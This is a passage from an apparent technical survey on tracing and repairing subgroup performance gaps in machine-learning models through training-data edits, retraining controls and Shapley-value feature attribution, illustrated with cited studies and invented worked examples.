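A hospital may have rules against deleting records, and a small company may be unable to buy more data. Richardson, Sattigeri and colleagues (2023), in *Add-Remove-or-Relabel*, start from these constraints. They describe four kinds of practitioner: one with no restrictions, one bound by rules about changing data, one without access to new data, and an outside auditor who can only query the model. They then offer a choice of simple repairs, all based on the influence of single examples on a fairness measure:

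- remove the examples that widen the gap;
- duplicate the examples that narrow it;
- relabel the examples that widen it;
- for each example that widens the gap, duplicate the most similar training example with the opposite label;
- add new examples that should narrow it.

A developer who isn't allowed to delete a training example can instead duplicate a similar one with the opposite label. For example, if the record of an older customer with good credit widens the gap, the developer can keep it and double the weight of a similar customer's record with bad credit. The auditor can only recommend data for the model's owner to collect.

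Richardson and colleagues tested the repairs on COMPAS, Adult and a dataset of more than 20,000 law students. They used logistic regression, which let them compute the Hessian exactly, and retrained the model after each repair. Removal gave the best results overall, but the ranking of the other repairs depended on the dataset and the measure. Making all the changes at once often worked about as well as recalculating the influences after each round, and it leaves a simpler record of what the developer changed. Relabelling rests on the assumption that examples which widen the gap may have wrong labels, which the researchers did not check.

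New examples have no influence on a model that has not yet been trained on them, so their influence has to be predicted. Richardson and colleagues trained a second model to predict influence from an example's features and label, and choosing new data by its predictions reduced unfairness. Choosing by an estimate that used only the original model's outputs had no consistent benefit. So for now, an auditor needs the owner's cooperation to give reliable advice about which data to add.

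### Flipping labels to test a single decision

The methods so far explain differences between subgroups, but a person who has been refused a loan may want to know whether biased labels affected that one decision. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) looks for a "counterfactual dataset", a copy of the training data with a few labels flipped so that a neural network trained on it reaches a different decision about that person.

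To choose the labels, they use two rankings. One comes from linear regression, where the prediction for a person is a weighted sum of all the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

The weights depend only on the features, so flipping label i from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by exactly zᵢ. The other ranking orders training examples by how many of the network's neurons respond to them in the same way as to the person. Kim and colleagues average the two rankings, flip the labels at the top of the list, retrain and check the prediction. If it has not changed, they flip more labels, up to about 0.1% of the training set. They report only counterfactual datasets that changed the prediction after retraining.

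On three small datasets, where they could flip only one label, they also tried every eligible flip. Flipping a single label could change the prediction for 65 of 313 people, and their method found 61 of these cases. On four larger datasets, including COMPAS and Adult, the method changed the prediction for 113 of 800 people. Flipping random labels and flipping the labels of the most similar training examples each changed it for 39. Influence functions were too slow to compare, taking between one and 70 hours per person even on a small dataset of students.

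In one case from COMPAS, flipping two labels was enough. One belonged to someone with the same record as the person under test, and the other to someone who differed only in having two fewer prior offences. An explanation like this is easy to understand and gives the person something specific to challenge.

This does not show that the decision was unfair, because the method finds labels that affect the prediction without any evidence that they are wrong. Some predictions may also change through random variation between training runs. On Adult, the search retrained the network about 200 times per person on average, so each prediction had many opportunities to change by chance. Retraining just as often on the original labels would show how many predictions change anyway. The method did better than random flips, though, which suggests that the choice of labels does matter.

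Kim and colleagues' method could help explain a gap between subgroups, although they do not compare subgroups themselves. If a few labels can overturn many more decisions in subgroup B than in A, the model probably has a higher variance for B, and adding more cases from B should help.

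## When a successful repair shows the cause

Suppose a hospital removes 100 X-rays made with an old scanner from its training data, retrains its classifier and sees the gap between subgroups A and B fall from 12 points to 5. It is natural to conclude that the old scanner caused the gap, but that follows only if four things are true:

1. The change altered only the factor that gets the blame.
2. The effect is larger than the variation between training runs on identical data.
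3. The effect holds on fresh test data.
4. What closed the gap is also what opened it.

An experiment can meet the first three conditions and still point to the wrong cause.

### Separating size from base rate

Removing a subset makes the training set smaller and usually changes the subgroups' base rates. In an invented version of the scanner case, the training set holds 500 patients from subgroup A, 200 of them ill, and 500 from subgroup B, 100 of them ill. All 100 of the old scanner's X-rays come from A, and 80 of them show illness. Three control experiments each remove 100 patients chosen without regard to the scanner.

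| Patients removed | A's share of the data | A's base rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 12 points |
| 100 at random from both subgroups | 50% | 40% | 12 points |
| 100 at random from A | 44% | 40% | 11 points |
| 100 from A, 80 of them ill | 44% | 30% | 7 points |
| The old scanner's 100 | 44% | 30% | 5 points |

Size alone has no effect on the gap. Of the 7 points, reducing A's share accounts for 1 and lowering A's base rate for another 4, which leaves only 2 for the scanner. When a pattern has high causal responsibility in Gopher's sense, most of that responsibility could likewise come from base rates. Base rates may also partly explain why Rolf and colleagues got better results without their largest skin-image study.

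In *ReuScope*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran similar controls on images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera. The task was to sort the images into ten classes. The Kvasir-Capsule collection supplied 72% of the training images, and the researchers retrained without it. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Training set | Images | All sources | Other sources only |
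|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 37,607 | 82.5% | 74.5% |
| Without Kvasir-Capsule | 10,591 | 61.2% | 75.9% |
| Random sample | 10,596 | 77.9% | 69.5% |
| Same class counts as without Kvasir-Capsule | 10,591 | 73.8% | 39.1% |

Removing Kvasir-Capsule from the training data lowered performance on images from all sources by 21 points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by less than 5. Most of the loss therefore came from which images were removed rather than how many.

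The control for class counts was flawed because the researchers filled each class with Kvasir-Capsule images first and used other sources only when those ran out. As a result, an image's source helped to predict its class, much like the hospital shortcut that Compton and colleagues found. Replacing 66 Kvasir-Capsule ulcer images with 66 from another source raised balanced accuracy on the other sources by 9.8 points. A control for base rates should therefore match the labels within each source and subgroup wherever there are enough cases.

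### Repeated runs and fresh test data

Chance variation in subgroup scores can look like a repair. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tests two standard ways of reducing bias in models that predict students' answers. It measures bias as the area between the two subgroups' ROC curves, which show how well the model ranks cases in each subgroup. With one exception, the methods changed this area by at most 0.0015, while changing the random seed alone could change it by about 0.003. In the exception, the area fell by 0.014, but this fall was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and AUROC dropped from 0.839 to 0.711.

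Fresh test data protect against choosing a repair that did well on one test set by luck. But even new test cases may closely resemble the training cases. All 41 Kvasir-Capsule videos that supplied training images also supplied test images, and the typical test image was one frame away from a training image. A model could do well on such images partly because it had seen almost the same scene in training.

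On a separate test of 4,385 images from one hospital group, balanced accuracy was 28.0% for models trained on everything, 27.9% for those trained on a random sample, and 26.9% for those trained on the other sources alone. The random sample's advantage over the other sources had therefore fallen from 17 points to 1. The effect of removing Kvasir-Capsule also changed from harmful to slightly helpful when the test covered only the other sources. Anyone claiming that a subset "causes" good or bad performance therefore has to specify the population on which performance is measured.

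### A repair that leaves the cause in place

Adding correctly labelled data can hide the effect of bad labels. Suppose clerks recorded 20% of B's ill patients as healthy and made no mistakes in A. By the calculation in the previous section, a classifier that fits these records predicts illness in B only when the true risk is above 62.5%, compared with 50% in A. If the hospital doubles B's data by adding correctly labelled patients, the share of ill patients recorded as healthy falls to 10% and B's threshold falls to 55.6%. If it adds three times as many new patients as old ones, the threshold falls to 52.6%.

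The gap shrinks, and the developers may conclude that B had too few cases. But correcting the original labels would have brought the threshold down to 50% without a single new patient. Two further experiments would show what was wrong:

- Correct the labels and add nobody. If bad labels are the cause, the gap should close.
- Add patients whom the same clerks have labelled. If scarcity is the cause, this should help too.

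Label errors can cause a performance gap even when they affect more than one subgroup. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, a paper from 2023, describes an experiment on images in which 30% of the examples belonged to a minority group. The models were trained with methods designed to tolerate label errors. Calibration for the minority still worsened at low error rates, while calibration for the majority stayed stable until about a quarter of the labels were wrong.

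Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) show how far extra data can compensate for label errors in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. Their networks recognised over 90% of handwritten digits after training on 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. With ten possible digits, about 10 of the 100 random labels are right by chance. The right answer therefore has about 11 labels in every 101, against 10 for each wrong answer, and a network can detect that difference if the dataset is large enough. One-sided errors like the clerks' don't average out this way.

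Misleading correlations and under-representation are also hard to tell apart by their effects. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, derives a rule for when they do equal damage to worst-group accuracy, assuming that the groups' features overlap. A correlation of strength α matches an imbalance between groups of about

(1 + α)/(1 − α) to 1

so a correlation of 0.5 does as much harm as a 3-to-1 imbalance. The predictions held to within 3% on six datasets. Mehta presents this as good news, because methods developed for one problem can be used on the other. It also means that a method's success is weak evidence about which problem the data had.

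### Causes that hide each other

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a subset didn't contribute to the gap because removing it changed nothing. Suppose two hospitals each supply many X-rays in which ill men have chest drains and ill women do not. Either hospital's X-rays are enough to make the classifier rely on drains, so it still misses ill women after one hospital's X-rays are removed.

| Training data | Gap |
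|---|---|
| Both hospitals' X-rays included | 12 points |
| First hospital's removed | 11 points |
| Second hospital's removed | 11 points |
| Both removed | 2 points |

Tested one at a time, each hospital seems to account for 1 point. Together they account for 10.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. The paper is about the parts of a neural network, but the argument applies equally to training data. The remedies are to remove candidate causes together and to test the effect of adding them as well as removing them. In the X-ray example, adding one hospital's images to a training set with images from neither hospital raises the gap from 2 points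 to 11, which shows that those images can widen the gap on their own.

Mueller concedes that causes inside a network usually add up at least partly, so each has some measurable effect. But a small effect is hard to distinguish from the variation between runs. Testing combinations also takes many runs, since 20 candidate subsets form 190 pairs.

Influence estimates share this weakness. *Simfluence* (2023) points out that influence functions split credit among redundant examples, so 100 examples that teach something essential can all rank below one that teaches something minor but unique. The interaction term of Heo and colleagues would not fix the X-ray example, because the second removal in that example achieves far more than the first. When the loss curves upwards, their term can only reduce the predicted benefit of removing a set.

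Redundancy probably becomes more common as datasets grow. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained groups of models on overlapping parts of the data so they could erase a source by switching off every model trained on it. With small training sets, erasing the right source visibly changed a generated image. As the training sets grew, erasing any single source had less effect, and eventually some images could not be attributed to any one source. Dai and Gifford did not erase several sources together, so a few similar sources may still have been responsible for those images.

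### Editing a language model's training data

The most careful design of this kind comes from Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*. They worked with OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data and checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) are public. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest at some checkpoint.
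2. Find documents that might be responsible in the training data just before that checkpoint.
3. Edit or replace those documents, go back to the previous checkpoint and train again on the altered data.

Everything else stays the same, including the order of the other documents. Replacement documents are nearly always exactly as long as the originals, so the amount of data does not change. The researchers also repeated every run three or five times and, in the study of facts, tracked questions that the edit should not affect.

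That study covered facts such as the capital of France. The researchers replaced every document that mentioned both "France" and "Paris", and did the same for the other facts the model had just learned. This changed between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above what the model would score by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name eliminated the learning, but required changing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on the other questions hardly changed. Moving documents with both names earlier in training made the model learn the facts sooner, which is the kind of test by addition that Mueller recommends.

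The study of gender bias comes closest to examining a performance gap between subgroups. Each test sentence mentioned two professions and a pronoun, and the model had to say which profession the pronoun referred to. The gap was the difference in accuracy between pronouns that fitted the stereotype and pronouns that did not. Swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned the relevant professions changed less than 1% of the text, and the gap shrank for both model sizes and for both male and female stereotypes. Such a small edit leaves few other explanations for the improvement, although the larger model's results come from only 29 and 18 sentence pairs.

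A third study used multiple-choice questions that the model had just learned to answer. The researchers found the 1,000 documents most relevant to each question, either by matching keywords or by using a trained model to compare meanings, and replaced them. The table shows the model's accuracy on those questions.

| Questions | Model size (parameters) | Original data, rerun | Keyword matches replaced | Meaning matches replaced |
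|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Nadkarni and colleagues had chosen questions that the model answered correctly at that checkpoint, so its original accuracy was 100%. When they repeated the same training on the same data, accuracy was 10 to 22 points lower. They attribute the differences between identical runs to noise from spreading the work across many processors. Without these reruns, they would have mistaken this loss for an effect of the missing documents.

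Even the largest drops left accuracy about 20 points or more above the baseline of 25% to 28%. Nadkarni and colleagues say that they neither expected nor claimed to target the sole cause in any of the studies, and that their results show they did not. Earlier training data and facts that the model pieced together from several documents may also have contributed. The matching was also imprecise. GPT-5 judged samples of the matched documents and found that between 10% and 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and method.

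In these experiments, something counts as a cause if changing it measurably changes the behaviour, even if other causes remain. That standard is also sensible for gaps between subgroups. By this standard, the results support the claim that pronouns near profession words contribute to the bias, but not that they explain all of it. The experiments also cover only short stretches of early training, so they don't show how much of the effect would survive in a finished model.

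### Comparing two models and explaining one case

Retraining compares two models but does not explain what happened to one person. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *GUDA*, where they study which group of training images, such as an artistic style, contributed most to an image generated by a diffusion model. They call their method counterfactual, meaning that it compares models trained with and without the group, and specify that they do not mean a causal counterfactual about an individual case.

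The same limit applies to a misdiagnosed patient. Suppose 60% of models trained on the original data diagnose her correctly, and 90% of those trained on the repaired data do, so the repair has improved her chances. If the hospital's original model misdiagnosed her and its new one diagnoses her correctly, the change might still be luck, because many models trained on the original data would also have diagnosed her correctly.

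Murata and colleagues' results suggest that attributions for single cases are fragile. To avoid retraining for every group, they fine-tune the full model to unlearn one group at a time. On CIFAR-10, this method picked the same most influential class as retraining did for 72.7% of 2,048 generated images, and took 2 hours instead of 208. Even with retraining, two ways of scoring how well a model accounts for an image agreed on the most influential class only 68% of the time. And because each comparison leaves out one group, two styles that can stand in for each other might both receive low scores.

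### When a repair is enough

The cause of a gap often doesn't matter as long as the gap closes. If repeated runs show an improvement on fresh data from the patients the model will serve, and no subgroup does worse, the hospital can use the new model without knowing whether scarce data or bad labels caused the gap.

A repair can stop working when the data change. In the clerks example, B began with 1,000 patients, and adding another 1,000 with correct labels lowered the threshold to 55.6%. If the hospital then adds 2,000 routine records from the same clerks, the threshold rises back to 58.8% and the gap widens again, even though B now has four times as many cases as at the start. A change of population can also undo a repair. Dropping Kvasir-Capsule would be reasonable for a clinic whose patients resemble those in the other sources, but a very bad choice if they resemble those in Kvasir-Capsule.

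The cause also matters when a repair only partly works and developers must choose another. For predicting which reviews are helpful, Schrouff and colleagues recommend a penalty that makes predictions independent of the misleading word endings, without balancing the data first. For digits with a second misleading mark, they point to methods that handle several attributes at once. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) suggests that unnoticed differences in how a disease looks in different groups may be why some bias-reduction methods fail. Where such differences are unfair, it is unclear whether anything other than better data would help.

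Finally, the test labels may have the same fault as the training labels. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives the example of a language model that extracts disease labels from radiology reports less accurately in some languages. If patients with reports in one language seem healthier, they may really be healthier, or the labels may omit their illnesses. Both explanations can fit the dataset equally well, so retraining cannot show which is true. Someone who reads the language has to check a sample of the reports.

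## How feature attribution explains a gap, and how the two kinds of explanation compare

Retraining experiments trace a performance gap to the training data, whereas feature attribution divides it among the trained model's inputs. Feature attribution might show a developer that income accounts for most of the difference between two subgroups' credit scores, but not why the model came to give income so much weight.

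### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In feature attribution, the players are the features and the payoff is usually the model's prediction for one person. If v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the features in set S, and n is the number of features, the Shapley value of feature k is

φₖ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with k) − v(S)]

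where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out k. This is the same as revealing the features one at a time, noting how far the prediction moves when k appears, and averaging over every possible order. The values always add up to the difference between the full prediction and the prediction with nothing revealed.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the usual solution is to fill in values from reference data, such as the records of other customers. Zhu, Bian and You (2025) point out in *FairSHAP* that the choice of reference data strongly affects the results.

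Suppose a lender's model predicts the chance of repayment as

0.2 + 0.01 × income in thousands + 0.02 × years in current job

The average customer has an income of 35 and has spent 5 years in the job, so the prediction with nothing revealed is 0.65. For a customer with an income of 25 and 8 years in the job, the full prediction is 0.61. Her income contributes 0.01 × (25 − 35), or −0.10, and her years in the job contribute 0.02 × (8 − 5), or +0.06. The order in which the features are revealed makes no difference here because the model is linear.

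### Splitting a gap in predictions or in loss

Now divide the customers into two subgroups of equal size, A and B. Members of A have an average income of 40 and 6 years in the job, and members of B have 30 and 4. The average prediction is 0.72 for A and 0.58 for B. Income contributes +0.05 on average in A and −0.05 in B, while job history contributes +0.02 and −0.02. The gap of 14 points therefore consists of 10 points from income and 4 from job history. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of the documentation for the widely used SHAP software library, notes that the gap can be split this way for any model, because each person's Shapley values add up to the model's output.

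This is a gap in predictions, which need not involve any error. If 72% of A and 58% of B really do repay, the predictions are right on average. To explain a gap in performance, developers can use the loss as the payoff. Suppose the customer above repays her loan:

| Features revealed | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.1225 |
| Income | 0.55 | 0.2025 |
| Job history | 0.71 | 0.0841 |
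| Both | 0.61 | 0.1521 |

Revealing her income raises the error by 0.080 if done before revealing her job history and by 0.068 if done after, so the Shapley value of income is the average, 0.074. The Shapley value of job history is −0.044. The two values add up to the total rise in error of 0.030.

Averaging these contributions within each subgroup divides the gap in loss among the features, except for a remainder that none of them explains. Even if the model predicted 0.65 for everyone, the average squared error would be 0.207 in A and 0.249 in B because their base rates differ.

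### Features that matter more in one subgroup

In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) look for features that matter much more, or much less, in one subgroup than in the whole dataset. They use an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Suppose teachers steer bright students in the majority group towards finance and bright students in a small minority group towards mathematics. A classifier that picks out finance students will find most of the bright students but miss those in the minority.

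Their measure, feature importance disparity, is usually

|average importance in the subgroup − average importance in the whole dataset|

The search covers subgroups that combine several protected attributes, such as race, sex and age. It also allows partial membership, for example for people of mixed race. Because there are too many combinations to check one by one, the algorithm treats the search as a game between two players, in which one chooses the subgroup and the other enforces limits on its size.

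They tested four measures of feature importance on data about students, reoffending, bank customers and the US census. Every combination of dataset and measure they tested produced subgroups with large disparities, which they confirmed on held-out data. In about half the cases, combining attributes revealed a larger disparity than any single attribute did. They report that age was 225 times as important in one census subgroup as in the whole population.

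Such ratios can mislead, because positive and negative contributions cancel. In the lender example, income's average Shapley value is zero over all customers and −0.05 in B, so the ratio is infinite even though the model uses income in the same way for everybody. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between a feature and the protected attributes can produce part of a disparity.

The finance example also shows a limit of explaining a fixed model. If a classifier uses only finance, mathematics has zero importance in every subgroup, so no attribution of the classifier's output would show that mathematics identifies the bright minority students. One of the four measures avoids this problem by fitting a new linear regression to the subgroup and comparing the coefficients, which is already a small retraining experiment.

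Their main example comes from COMPAS, where the number of prior offences mattered more for a subgroup consisting largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training set. The classifier was about 1% less accurate for this subgroup than overall. Training a separate model on the subgroup raised its accuracy there by 7%, lowered the false-positive rate by 7.5% and more than halved the disparity in the importance of prior offences. The gain in accuracy suggests that the shared model fitted the subgroup badly. The smaller disparity is harder to interpret, because a subgroup's average Shapley values shrink towards zero when the subgroup itself supplies the reference data. Dropping prior offences from the inputs also reduced unfairness, but noticeably hurt performance.

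Subgroups with large disparities in feature importance also tended to have unequal error rates, though not always to their disadvantage. When the researchers instead searched for the subgroups with the most unequal false-positive rates, they found disparities in feature importance too, but much smaller ones.

### Attributing a drop in performance to shifts in the data

A model may do worse at a new hospital, or worse for heart-failure patients than for patients in general. Several methods keep the model fixed and trace the drop to particular differences between the two populations.

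*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values with distributions as the players. For example, one player might be the distribution of age and another might be the risk of death given age and laboratory results. The payoff for a set of players is the change in performance when only those distributions switch from the source population, where the model was developed, to the target population. No hospital has such a mixture of patients, so the method reweights real patients to imitate it. The user must supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, because the same drop could come from a shift in the features or the outcome, and the right attribution depends on which causes the other.

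The researchers tested this with a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They removed some older patients from the Midwestern portion of eICU, an American dataset, to create a known difference, then trained the model on the remaining Midwestern patients and applied it to patients from the South. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted risks, was 0.0424 in the Midwest and 0.0790 in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the difference to age. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients and retrained, the southern error fell to 0.0705 and the gap narrowed by 36.6%. Adding the 250 available southern patients instead reduced the southern error only to 0.0776.

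This is unusually good evidence for a feature-level explanation, because the researchers used the explanation to choose new training data and then retrained the model. But more than a third of the narrowing in the gap came from the Midwestern error rising to 0.0473.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, do without a full causal graph. They first split the drop into three parts:

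- the effect of a shift in baseline variables, such as age and sex;
- the effect of a shift in the other features among people with the same baseline variables;
- the effect of a shift in the outcome among people with the same features.

For each of the last two parts, they then calculate Shapley values for single features. They score each set of features by the share of the variation in performance changes, across different kinds of people, that a shift in those features can explain. This share is similar to the R² of a regression.

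One model predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was 70% accurate for patients in general but 53% accurate for those with heart failure, mostly because the features were distributed differently in the two groups. Comparing the groups' averages flagged nearly every variable, while the decomposition singled out two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

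A second model, which predicted public health insurance, was 84% accurate in Nebraska but only 66% accurate in Louisiana. The main cause was an outcome shift, meaning that people with the same features had different outcomes in the two states, and income was the most important feature. The standard advice for an outcome shift is to collect data from the new population, whereas the usual remedy when only the mix of features has shifted is to reweight the original data and retrain. Feng and colleagues add that a feature's importance for the outcome shift may also come from a missing variable, measurement error or a different definition of the outcome.

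Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, concentrate on shifts in the outcome. Their method, SGShift, keeps the original model and fits a correction to data from the target population:

corrected output = original output + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₙxₙ

A penalty pushes most of the coefficients δ to zero. The features with nonzero coefficients are those whose relation to the outcome appears to have changed. In hospital data, for example, the association between respiratory failure and COVID-19 hospitalisation weakened after the Omicron variant appeared. Fitting a separate model to each population and subtracting one from the other would combine the errors of both models, and would work poorly when there are few target cases.

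A coefficient can also differ from zero because the original model never fitted that feature well. One version of SGShift therefore adds a shared correction that absorbs errors common to both populations. This should help when the model is too rigid to fit either population. It is less likely to help when the model learned from too few cases like those in the target population. The resulting errors may hardly appear in the source data, so they can still be mistaken for a changed relation.

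### Changing the inputs instead of the training set

A hospital that has bought a model may be unable to retrain it. For such cases, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, alter the disadvantaged subgroup's features before the classifier receives them. Their algorithm searches for a feature distribution that minimises the gap, then changes people's records as little as possible to match it.

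On Adult, the original model missed 63.9% of high-earning women and 47.8% of high-earning men. After the alteration, it missed 48.3% of the women. To achieve statistical parity, the algorithm raised the share of women recorded as married from 18% to 39%, which fits Gopher's finding that marriage drives the gap in that dataset. These changes make the women's records false, but they show what the model responds to.

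On COMPAS, the gap in missed positives between white and non-white people fell only from 13.7 to 8.8 points. Wang and colleagues prove that if even the best alteration leaves a gap, people with the same features must have different risks in the two subgroups. In practice, an imperfect search or a small sample could also leave a gap.

### Two identical models with different faults

Feature attribution cannot show how a model learned its weights. Suppose a disease occurs only in people with a certain blood marker, and the true risk for people with the marker is 40% in subgroup A and 60% in subgroup B. A small hospital and a large hospital each train a model that uses the marker and the subgroup. Each hospital has 2,000 patients from A with the marker, and 800 of them are ill. Both models learn the correct risk for A.

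The small hospital's labels are correct, but it has only 20 patients from B with the marker, and by chance only 9 of them are ill. The large hospital has 2,000 such patients, but its clerks recorded a quarter of the ill ones as healthy.

| | Small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients from B with the marker | 20 | 2,000 |
| Actually ill | 9 | 1,200 |
| Recorded as ill | 9 | 900 |
| Predicted risk | 45% | 45% |
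| Contribution of the marker | 42.5 points | 42.5 points |
| Contribution of the subgroup | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Predicted risk after adding 2,000 patients whom the same staff labelled | 60% | 45% |
| Predicted risk after correcting the labels | 45% | 60% |

The models have the same weights, and both wrongly treat people in B with the marker as more likely healthy than ill. If half of each subgroup has the marker, both models are 80% accurate for A and 70% for B. The contributions in the table are Shapley values for a patient from B with the marker, using a patient from A without it as the reference. They are the same for both models, as are the results of any other method that examines only the finished model with the same test cases and reference data.

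But the hospitals need different repairs. The small hospital should collect more patients from B and would gain nothing from checking its labels. Doubling the large hospital's data would not change the prediction. A developer who sees the attribution might try removing the subgroup from the inputs, but this would not help either hospital, because the pooled risk for people with the marker would be about 40% at one and 42.5% at the other.

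Retraining each hospital's model on resampled training data would distinguish the two situations. The small hospital's prediction would typically move by about 11 points, and in roughly a quarter of the samples it would rise above 50%, which suggests a shortage of cases. The large hospital's prediction would move by about 1 point. This rules out a shortage there, so the labels are worth checking.

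### When feature attribution finds what reweighting cannot

The reverse also happens. Suppose that, at a certain income, 20% of people in Nebraska and 60% of people in Louisiana have public health insurance. A model that uses income but not state as an input must make the same prediction for both groups. Giving more weight to Louisianans in training can move the predicted probability anywhere between 20% and 60%, but the classifier must still predict either that everyone at that income has public insurance or that no one does. Predicting that no one does is right for 80% of Nebraskans and 40% of Louisianans, and predicting that everyone does is right for 20% and 60%. With state as an input, the classifier could be right for 80% of Nebraskans and 60% of Louisianans.

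A developer who tried several weightings would find that improving results for one state worsened them for the other, which would suggest a conflict between the states but not identify the column behind it. The decomposition by Feng and colleagues pointed to income in their real insurance data, and they suggest that the cost of living may differ between Nebraska and Louisiana. A developer can follow this up by adding the cost of living to the inputs. Until someone records such a variable, adding more rows cannot remove the noise or bias caused by its absence.

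Feature attribution can also expose a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected attribute. If a lender removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcodes, splitting the approval gap by feature may show that most of it comes through the postcode. Rebalancing the training data might shrink the gap without revealing the proxy.

Sometimes nobody can rerun the decisions with altered inputs, for example because a loan officer makes the final decision. For such cases, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes using the statistical dependence among the feature, the decision and the protected attribute to estimate a feature's contribution to the gap. It calls the result a "potential" contribution. This qualification is important because a postcode can be related to both ethnicity and the decision without influencing the loan officer.

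### What the shared mathematics leaves different

Zhang and colleagues argue that feature attribution and data attribution apply the same techniques to different objects. They include a third kind, component attribution, which scores internal parts of a model such as neurons or layers. The table shows a few of the dozens of methods they compare.

| Technique | Features | Training examples | Components |
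|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or alter one item and measure the change | Occlusion, which covers part of an image | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use derivatives | Gradients of the output | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels and TRAK | COAR |

Feature attribution and data attribution methods often correspond closely. LIME switches features on and off and fits a linear model to the predictions, while a datamodel does the same with training examples. The methods also share weaknesses. Removing one item at a time misses interactions, whether the items are two correlated features or two hospitals whose data lead the model to learn the same shortcut. Repeated runs of one method can give different results, and exact Shapley values quickly require too much computation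 as the number of items grows. Zhang and colleagues hope that solutions in one field will carry over to the others.

The shared formulas still answer different questions. For feature attribution, v(S) is the output of one finished model with some inputs hidden. For data attribution, it is the output of a new model trained on some of the examples. This leads to several practical differences:

- With 20 features, there are about a million sets to evaluate, and each needs only predictions. With 20 training examples there are just as many sets, but each needs a new training run.
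- A missing feature needs a substitute value, so feature attribution depends on the reference data. A missing training example needs no substitute.
- A finished model normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input. Retraining on the same data may not give the same model.

In the two-hospital example, the same Shapley value formula could divide the prediction between the marker and the subgroup, or among the patients in the training set. Only the division among patients can differ between the hospitals.

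Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that the three fields have their own aims and standards and will benefit from staying separate. They reply that the kinds of attribution complement one another. For example, feature attribution may show no reliance on a sensitive feature, while component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern. This is a good reason to combine the methods rather than substitute one for another.

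### Using feature scores to choose data edits

FairSHAP combines the two approaches by using Shapley values to decide which entries in the training data to change. Its payoff is not accuracy but "discriminative risk", the amount by which a person's predicted risk changes when only the sensitive attribute changes. The method has five steps:

1. Train a model and divide the training set into two subgroups.
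2. Match each person with the most similar person in the other subgroup.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to the person's discriminative risk, using the matched data as the reference.
4. Replace every value whose contribution is at least 0.05 with the matched person's value.
5. Retrain on the altered data.

Zhu and colleagues tested FairSHAP on five datasets, using both sex and race for COMPAS. On Adult, FairSHAP changed about 0.1% of the training data. The statistical parity gap fell from 18.1 to 15.6 points and the equal opportunity gap fell from 7.4 to 3.9, while accuracy fell by 0.3 points. When they replaced a similar number of randomly chosen values with those of matched people, the parity gap was 18.2 points. The Shapley values therefore seem to have identified useful edits in this dataset.

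The results elsewhere are less clear. On the German credit data, the gap in equal opportunity fell from 12.9 to 11.3 points, but completely random edits reduced it to 9.7. The scores varied by 6 to 11 points between test splits, so none of these differences is reliable. The gap in predictive parity widened in four of the six comparisons, including a rise from 13.4 to 18.5 points on the German data.

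Zhu and colleagues also give a proof that each replacement reduces a person's discriminative risk by at least the threshold. The proof relies on the contributions simply adding up, which they don't when features interact. In the two-hospital example, the marker's Shapley value is 42.5 points, but replacing "marker present" with "marker absent" lowers the prediction by 45. The proof also applies only to the original model, so testing whether the edits work requires retraining. As with Gopher's edits, a successful change doesn't show that the original record was wrong.

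### Following a feature after a deletion

Developers can also use the methods in the opposite order, changing the training data first and then checking which features account for the change in the gap. A change in a feature's importance means little if the feature no longer varies in the remaining data, as happened in FairDebugger's results for police stops.

Suppose the lender deletes a suspicious set of records and retrains, and the gap in average predictions falls from 14 points to 9. The table shows two ways this could happen.

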